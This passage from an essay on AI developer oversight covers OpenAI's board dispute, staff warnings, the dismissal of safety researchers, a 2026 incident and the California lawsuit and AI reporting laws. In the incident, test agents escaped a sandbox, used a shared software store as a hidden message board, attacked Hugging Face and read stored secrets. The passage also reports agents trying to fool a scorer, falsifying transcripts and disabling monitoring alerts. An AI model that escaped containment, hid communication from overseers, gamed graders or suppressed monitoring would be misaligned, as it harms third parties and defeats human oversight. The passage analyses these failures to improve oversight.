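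The trial also produced evidence of reviews that worked, in Kolter's testimony about the two delays his committee had asked for.

### Directors who doubted their chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned as CEO within days.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading scientist, confided his concerns to her. She said there was no single cause, and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The memo also accused Altman of setting executives against each other, Ortutay and O'Brien report.

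According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but that it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive but depended on him for much of the information it would need to make that decision. Sutskever bypassed him by taking his concerns directly to the directors in a memo. To hear such concerns earlier, a board could meet regularly with senior staff without the chief executive present.

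Having the information was not enough for the board to control OpenAI in practice. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Sutskever signed it too, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Antena 3 reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and any OpenAI employee who left. The board formally controlled OpenAI, but another company could take most of what made it valuable by hiring its staff. Toner and McCauley left the board.

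An investigation commissioned by OpenAI found that Altman's "conduct did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. According to Transformer, the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. This makes the finding less reassuring, because many of the people with relevant knowledge worked for Altman. Still, the directors' testimony is mostly about whether they could trust him, so describing the whole dispute as one about an unsafe model would be an exaggeration.

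### Warnings about the 2026 tests

The evidence from 2026 has been less thoroughly tested than the earlier evidence. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees warned top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face.

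The reporters saw the messages, so the warning and the reply are documented. The claim that OpenAI then added no security protocols comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously (Business Standard reprint, 2026). According to a summary published with the article, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

The executives who set the schedule seem to have made the decision, and the testing staff carried it out. The employees' warning went directly to the executives, and no one blocked it. The published account doesn't establish whether the warning also reached the Safety and Security Committee. If it went only to the executives, the people who wanted the tests finished also judged an objection to them.

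The employees named the activity that later went wrong, which makes their warning more informative than a general complaint about safety. But as with the memos in the official inquiries, hindsight may make the warning look more decisive than it seemed at the time.

David Robinson, formerly OpenAI's safety transparency lead, left after more than three years at the company and then published an essay in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his argument that OpenAI fixes safety problems only once they appear, an approach he thinks guarantees failures. He cites the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wants AI developers to learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, which build in backups for when a machine or a person fails. Robinson worked close to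 the subject, but his essay describes a general tendency and doesn't identify a review that someone skipped.

Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman and Brockman replied that they didn't yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that it was fine if this delayed them.

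OpenAI can now cite a delay of that kind. Tom Duff Gordon, one of its policy heads, told British MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment hadn't progressed enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Duff Gordon's job is to present the company well, but the release didn't go ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI always puts its schedule before safety. The decision came after the Hugging Face attack, though, so it fits Robinson's description of a company that reacts to failures.

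### Three dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published the letter they had sent to the company's oversight bodies. The letter is both a first-hand document and their defence.

Korbak and colleagues give a different explanation for each dismissal. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they say he followed the company's policies as they stood, which "were being developed in real time". Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, so that people or software can read a model's reasoning and catch misbehaviour. They say he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They say Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and when she no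 longer needed it, she asked the IT staff to remove her access, but they didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI gave a different account from the three safety researchers it fired, saying an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, adds, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

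Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a commentary by Koch and two others, reports that Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral source.

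Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether the researchers broke a rule, OpenAI wanted to get rid of critics, or both. Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish the details of an investigation into named employees, but OpenAI could show the full file to the Safety and Security Committee, whose members could judge it in private.

The effect on other employees may not depend much on who is right. Someone who hears that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR, and doesn't know what he did wrong, may avoid METR altogether. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are already afraid to speak. OpenAI disagrees and says "often spirited and highly critical" debates about safety happen every day. Comparing how many concerns staff raised before and after October would provide better evidence than either claim.

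The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but the company included METR among the outside evaluators it announced in November.

### Secrets and witnesses

A developer has good reasons to keep secrets from its own staff. Under a need-to-know rule, employees can see only what their jobs require. This limits what a careless or dishonest employee can leak, and what a hacker can reach through one person's account. OpenAI has reason to worry about both. Outside security researchers told The New York Times they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that could have exposed its code and users' chats. They said the company initially disregarded them.

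The same rule reduces the number of colleagues who might notice an unsafe decision. Suppose each person who knows something has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year and, as in the earlier example, a 2% chance of recognising and reporting a safety problem. If everyone acts independently, the results are as follows.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak | Chance of at least one safety report |
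|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 87% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% |

Cutting access from 100 people to five makes a leak much less likely, but it reduces by nearly as much the chance that someone will report a problem.

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that OpenAI's first statement about the dismissals mentioned its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Wang's case concerned access, meaning what an employee can see, while Korbak's and Balesni's concerned handling, meaning whom an employee can tell. An employee can therefore know about a problem without knowing whether she is allowed to discuss it with METR. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. If its policies are as clear as it says, OpenAI should be able to publish the part about evaluators easily.

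A developer can sometimes disclose a safety problem without revealing a valuable secret. For example, a reviewer can learn that a test used an old copy of a model without seeing the model's weights, and the test's date is of little use to a thief. In other cases, explaining the problem requires revealing the secret. The Information had published an article about supposed new OpenAI architectures that would be harder to monitor, and the three researchers denied leaking it. The design of a new model is about as valuable a secret as an AI company has, but if the design hides the model's reasoning, the people responsible for monitoring the model need to know before the company builds it.

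One compromise is the small review team from the earlier example, with full access and the job of looking for problems. It could match the 100 witnesses' chance of a report while keeping the chance of a leak at 5%. But a company can more easily silence five people than 100, whether or not it means to. Korbak, Wang and Balesni all worked on safety, and their dismissal simultaneously removed three people who understood the evidence.

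### Companies that nobody has sued

Nearly all this testimony concerns OpenAI because Musk's lawsuit forced its current and former leaders to answer questions under oath about events that they might never have discussed publicly. xAI's safety record also came up, after Musk failed to keep it out, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). No comparable case has put the staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta on the stand, so the focus on OpenAI doesn't mean that it reviews its models worse than other developers do.

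Former employees with concerns may also stay quiet to keep their equity, especially if they need the money. Transformer reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics workers at technology and consulting firms with 6,000 employees or more. The interviewees generally found their colleagues friendly and willing to help. But the companies organised their work around product launches, so a recommendation that might delay one was unlikely to be adopted. Managers also rewarded measurable results, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling, a gap between a company's stated policies and its practice.

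Frequent reorganisations also set back ethics workers, who relied on knowing whom to ask and who would listen, and had to start again whenever their companies rearranged the teams. OpenAI's safety staff have had similar disruption. The company disbanded its superalignment team in 2024, and Campbell testified that OpenAI told her at the end of that year that it would dissolve her team too. Even if everyone on a dissolved team finds another job in the company, engineers with concerns no longer have an obvious place to raise them.

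The ethics workers dealt with issues such as fairness and privacy, and the research predates most companies' safety frameworks, so the findings may not describe a modern release review. The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, four of whom refused to be recorded. Many others declined to take part, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. People with complaints may have been more willing to participate, though those with the most serious complaints may have had the strongest reasons to refuse.

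## When overseers learned of the unsafe tests of 2026

The tests that went wrong in 2026 left computer logs, which can be used to calculate how long some overseers took to find out. Former employees, by contrast, describe events from memory, sometimes years later. The fullest record is of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August, with many events timed to the minute.

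### Three warnings before the attack

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. They could still fetch software from Artifactory, a shared store on OpenAI's machines. Agents discovered that they could leave each other messages there and use flaws in the store to reach the internet.

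An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found agents using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. The people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, Artifactory failed under heavy use by the agents. The next day staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff shut it down, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight, 47 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory came online.

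OpenAI says that the message board was "not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But one of its teams had seen the messages about 40 days before the July discovery, and the staff who handled the June alert had known for about a week. This looks like structural secrecy, even though no legal boundary separated the people who knew from the people who didn't.

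OpenAI was much quicker to tell an outside company about part of the problem. It reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July, one day after discovering the takeover. Security staff have a familiar routine for reporting a software flaw to its maker. OpenAI seems to have had no equally clear routine for a model that breaks out of a test, since it promises in its report to set new rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop the activity. Similarly, a written rule required NASA's managers to phone about rough seas but not about O-rings.

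### Two investigations of one attack

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

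Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and told law enforcement, but didn't know which model was behind it. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but switched to a model they could run themselves after the commercial models' safety filters blocked the material. The company also says it improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response.

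The date Hugging Face detected the attack is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face detected it on 11 July, which fits poorly with "earlier this week".

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Neither company had yet realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date of contact as 16 July.

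At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about a different attack, in which agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for OpenAI's security software.

The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory store in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they recognised the connection only when they compared what they had. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the address to OpenAI, but OpenAI had no alert about the attack on Hugging Face itself.

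OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported three days later that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, so outsiders still couldn't calculate how long OpenAI took to notice.

### How long each overseer waited

The table counts days from the start of each event. "At most" means that the overseer may have known earlier.

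| Event | Date | First to notice | Developer knew | Affected party knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents get past internet limits through Artifactory | 26 May | An OpenAI team | About the same day | About the same day (OpenAI's own systems) | 5 August (71 days) |
| Agents take over OpenAI's software store | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Partly on 27 June (1 day); more fully on 5 July (9 days) | Same as developer; JFrog heard of a flaw on 6 July (10 days) | 26 August (at most 61 days) |
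| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July (9 days) | Attack: 16 July (at most 5 days). Attacker: 20 July (9 days) | Attack: 16 July (5 days). Attacker: 21 July (10 days) |
| Agents break further into OpenAI's systems | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Same day | Same day | 5 August (17 days) |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | Unclear | 10 September (84 days) | 16 November (at most 151 days) |
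| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Unclear | 30 July at the latest | Unclear | 30 July (91–120 days after the earliest test) |

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack within five days because the victim announced it. Outsiders learned of events inside OpenAI only when the company described them, first at a security conference on 5 August and then in its technical report.

To announce an intrusion quickly, the victim also has to notice it. Hugging Face needed at most five days, while the Australian government waited 84 days. But hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, which may have made that intrusion easier to spot.

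### Divided responsibility or weak monitoring

Divided responsibility seems to have been the larger problem before the attack. The alert on 27 June worked, and staff correctly identified what the agents were doing. Better software might have found the same evidence sooner, but the on-call staff could still have let the test continue.

Weak monitoring better explains the delay after 8 July. Agents spent 11 days getting past OpenAI's controls before the alert of 19 July started the response that exposed them. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own system and now knows what to look for. Staff would also have had to respond to the alert differently than they did in June.

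The two explanations also overlap, because managers decide how much monitoring a test gets. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Two employees had warned executives about monitoring before the attack.

Legal boundaries seem to have mattered less. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure and that ExploitGym's maintainers did not help operate it. No contractor separated the agents from the staff who should have been watching them. The boundary between OpenAI and Hugging Face caused some delay, but neither company had an obvious reason to suspect the connection before 20 July.

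It is harder to establish what OpenAI's safety bodies knew. By 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had said that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review of the incident and receiving regular briefings. The technical report's list of key events times individual messages between agents to the minute, but it has no entry for the committee or the Safety Advisory Group. The committee missed a chance to object if it heard about the June alert before tests resumed on 7 July, but if it heard only after the attack, the people with the most authority over safety were among the last in the company to find out.

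### Cases with fewer dates

OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal, a government site for health statistics, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI and others identified some targets only after that attack, including databases of foreign governments' health information. If those databases include the Australian portal, at least 25 of the 84 days passed before anyone identified the breach.

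OpenAI could have spent the other 59 days finding the breach or deciding whom to tell. If it found the breach in late July, an unclear duty to report could plausibly explain the wait. If it found the breach on 9 September, almost all the delay came from failing to detect it. The date the government heard doesn't show which happened, and the two problems need different remedies.

It is similarly unclear why at least three months passed between Anthropic's earliest misconfigured test and its disclosure of the breaches. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes tests dating back to April, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The misconfiguration suggests a technical cause for the breaches, but the delay could reflect poor monitoring, a slow investigation or both.

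Google and Meta ran tests with a contractor, Irregular, so these could be the most useful cases for studying corporate structure. NPR reports that Meta found its AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. The table leaves out both companies' tests because calculating a meaningful lag would require both the date Irregular noticed a problem and the date it told the developer. A contractor might detect a breach faster because its job is to watch the test, but it might also wait for a client's permission before warning the victim.

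### What outside investigators could check

Most of the dates for when OpenAI learned what was happening come from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and received more than a thousand uncensored transcripts, so their account of the attack is fairly independent. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly every transcript they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, 7 to 13 July.

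The investigators didn't check what OpenAI's staff noticed in May or how the company responded on 19 and 20 July, and they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but they say that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge considering whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and say this affected some editing decisions but not their substantive claims.

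Even complete transcripts can mislead. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts, making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately received. The two reports may describe different records, but an investigator would want to compare transcripts with logs from the machines.

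The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. Interviews would be especially useful for explaining detection lags, since logs can record when an alert went off but not why someone decided it could wait.

### California sues both OpenAI entities

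California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. In its introduction, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to the nonprofit and the company together as "OpenAI" and doesn't divide the alleged conduct between them. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

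Naming both entities has practical advantages. A court order against both would also bind the Foundation's directors and safety committee, who are meant to supervise the company. Each entity would have to produce evidence as a party, and neither could simply blame the other in its absence. The Foundation may still argue that it only supervised the business. That defence would have some force under the *Bestfoods* test for parent companies, but Bonta is relying on California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

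Naming both entities could also increase the penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each entity would owe $200,000, which is very little for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, such as by counting misleading statements. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, which could matter much more.

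According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than the company had made public or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some could be much less serious, such as an agent visiting a forbidden website, and the total depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control.

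The count also depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched. After the Hugging Face attack, the company searched millions of past model runs for misbehaviour. A developer with a lower count might have safer agents, or might not have searched. The count is still troubling, because the state got it from the company it was investigating and had no list of incidents to check it against.

Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September. The complaint says the company's answers to his subpoenas consisted of publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knows about. If the complaint is right, neither this formal demand nor his office's right to quarterly meetings with senior staff got him a full account of the incidents.

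OpenAI denies obstructing him. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says that the company briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give several briefings without handing over the documents an investigator would need to check them.

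Pusateri also told reporters that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The breaches at Anthropic and Meta partly support this, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own tests. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that OpenAI points to its published reports and stronger safeguards. OpenAI made these replies to the press, and IBTimes UK noted that no court had yet ruled on the allegations.

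The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how the company found out. The complaint says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alert came first, on 19 July, and OpenAI understood its significance a day later, after talking with Hugging Face. But the report also says that staff saw agents evade restrictions in May and June, which supports Bonta's claim that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs.

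Bonta also alleges, the Associated Press reports, that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do that, a period without alerts is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

Fifteen states also want answers about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, whereas OpenAI describes an internal research model that it never intended to release. That difference could affect which rules apply.

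Myrow quotes Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, who thinks California's case could produce a fuller account through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. For each of the 80 or so incidents, the most useful evidence would be the dates when it happened, when someone at OpenAI noticed, and when that person told the safety committee. Myrow warns that the public may never see this evidence if the parties settle before trial.

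## What the law lets regulators see

OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but the state's AI safety law probably didn't require it to report most of those incidents. What regulators must be told depends on which legal entity has a duty to report, whether its affiliates count, and whether the duty begins before public release. Beyond those reports, how much regulators can find out depends on whether they can demand a company's internal records.

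The American state laws are very similar, and officials rely mostly on summaries under them, while European Union officials can ask for much more. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Law or agreement | Status | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Right to internal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | None in the law itself |
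| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | None in the law itself, though officials can consider new reporting rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | A redacted audit report |
| EU AI Act | Developers' duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Documents and access to the model |
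| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | None | None | None |

### California's use of affiliates

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies to the "frontier developer", the person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, sets out further duties for large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer with $300 million in revenue would count as large if a sister company had $250 million, so a group can't avoid the stricter rules by selling through another of its companies.

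Under SB 53, affiliates matter only for calculating a developer's revenue. A subsidiary that trains no models has no duty to report an incident, even if it runs the computers and holds the logs. Running the computers could arguably count as training the model, but the text doesn't settle the point. The parent must report incidents it discovers, but the law doesn't expressly require it to collect evidence from its subsidiaries.

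Some duties begin before release. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages risks from internal use and how it reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it doesn't have to tell anyone when it starts a training run, and it only has to summarise assessments it has made.

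SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. The developer must keep the removed passages for five years, but the law doesn't give officials a right to read them. The attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI therefore had to rest on other law. The outside audits that legislators dropped from the bill would have started in 2030, according to the California Assembly.

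Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. A $1 million penalty would be at most 0.2% of the corporate group's annual revenue for the smallest company that could owe one.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes. The group could compare the release with OpenAI's framework because the company had published both the framework and information about the release. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for internal deployment because the quarterly summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

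### Owners in New York

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment brought the law closer to California's, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power. Both states now use the same definition of an affiliate and the same $500 million revenue threshold.

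New York also makes large developers reveal who owns them. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars them from operating a frontier model in the state without filing an ownership statement. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement lists only owners of 50% or more of the developer. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost $1,000 a day.

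OpenAI would have to list both its Foundation and Microsoft, based on the stakes it announced in October 2025. If OpenAI went public and nobody held half of it, the list would be empty. The list could also leave out people who control a company but own little of it. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, so whether they are listed may depend on how officials interpret an "interest" in the company.

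The statement covers a developer's owners but not its subsidiaries, contractors or cloud partners. An official would have to ask the developer's listed contact which company holds a model's logs.

Two other clauses in the New York State Senate's amended bill matter when several companies share the work. One preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or entity was responsible for the harm. The other lets the state's new AI office consider requiring extra reporting, including more information after a critical incident. The office could plausibly use that power to ask which entity ran a test and when its staff first noticed a problem.

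### An auditor with more access than the state

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state AI safety law and the only one to require independent audits. Large developers must file ownership statements from January 2027, but they don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028.

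The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes.

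The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to make sure the developer, its employees and its contractors follow the rules. Because this assessment covers contractors, the auditor has a reason to ask about work done by another company. The requirement doesn't give the auditor a right to enter that company, though, so access may still depend on the developer's contract with it.

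The state receives the audit report with redactions, so officials can learn that an auditor found a serious problem without seeing all the evidence for it. The audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks and published information, not the section that requires developers to report incidents. An auditor might still find an unreported incident while checking whether the developer followed its framework.

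### The EU's larger powers

The EU AI Act places its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. A provider therefore still has these duties if it has another company train the model. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models normally apply above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

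*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that developers can comply with the EU AI Act by following a Code of Practice, whose safety chapter OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta hasn't, so it must demonstrate compliance in another way and may get more requests for information. The Act lets the European Commission demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model, including through access to source code, so officials don't have to rely on a developer's summary.

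The Code also requires more detailed incident reports than California does. California requires a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Signatories to the Code must explain the root cause and the chain of events, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their first report is due within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

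The Code deals with corporate structure most directly in its commitment to allocate responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. A signatory must decide who oversees these risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance that it is effective. The signatory divides these roles among its board, senior executives, operational teams and auditors. Kodama and Chen add that risk staff must have enough resources, independence and incentives to estimate risk correctly.

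This could prevent gaps where everyone assumes a colleague is responsible. But the roles follow levels of management more than legal entities, so a corporate group could assign all of them within its parent company without anyone asking who monitors the subsidiary's logs.

The law covers models less clearly before release. Under the Code, developers should assess risk throughout a model's life, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act didn't apply to the internal research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

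### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Under the commitments reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the monitoring, the internal team, and the outside auditor or evaluator.

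If companies follow it, the accord could let bad news reach directors without passing through the chief executive. None of its four commitments involves companies sending anything to a regulator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, did not.

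A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company misleads the public about keeping it. California makes a similar allegation in its lawsuit against OpenAI about the company's earlier statements on safety.

The federal government has a separate process for reviewing models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an order Trump signed in 2026 set a 30-day review period, after industry objected to a draft with 90 days. A pre-release review comes too late to catch an unsafe training run or months of internal use.

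### Tarnbrook's report to two regulators

Suppose Tarnbrook, the fictional developer, is large enough to be covered by both SB 53 and the EU's strictest rules, sells its model in Europe, and has signed the Code. Under the Code, it must also send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model by the time it is released.

| What went wrong | What California receives | What the EU's AI Office receives |
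|---|---|---|
| The safety team tested an old copy of the model | A summary of the tests, which need not give the copy's date | A fuller report, and the test records if it asks |
| The model tried to reach an outside address during a test | Nothing, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one | Nothing automatically, but it can ask for logs |
| Four hundred researchers used the model without approval | Nothing, because nobody assessed the risk | Perhaps a general account of internal risks |
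| Ostrey, the cloud partner, switched off the filter for businesses | A public report that lists the filter as a safeguard | The same claim, unless Tarnbrook checks Ostrey's settings |

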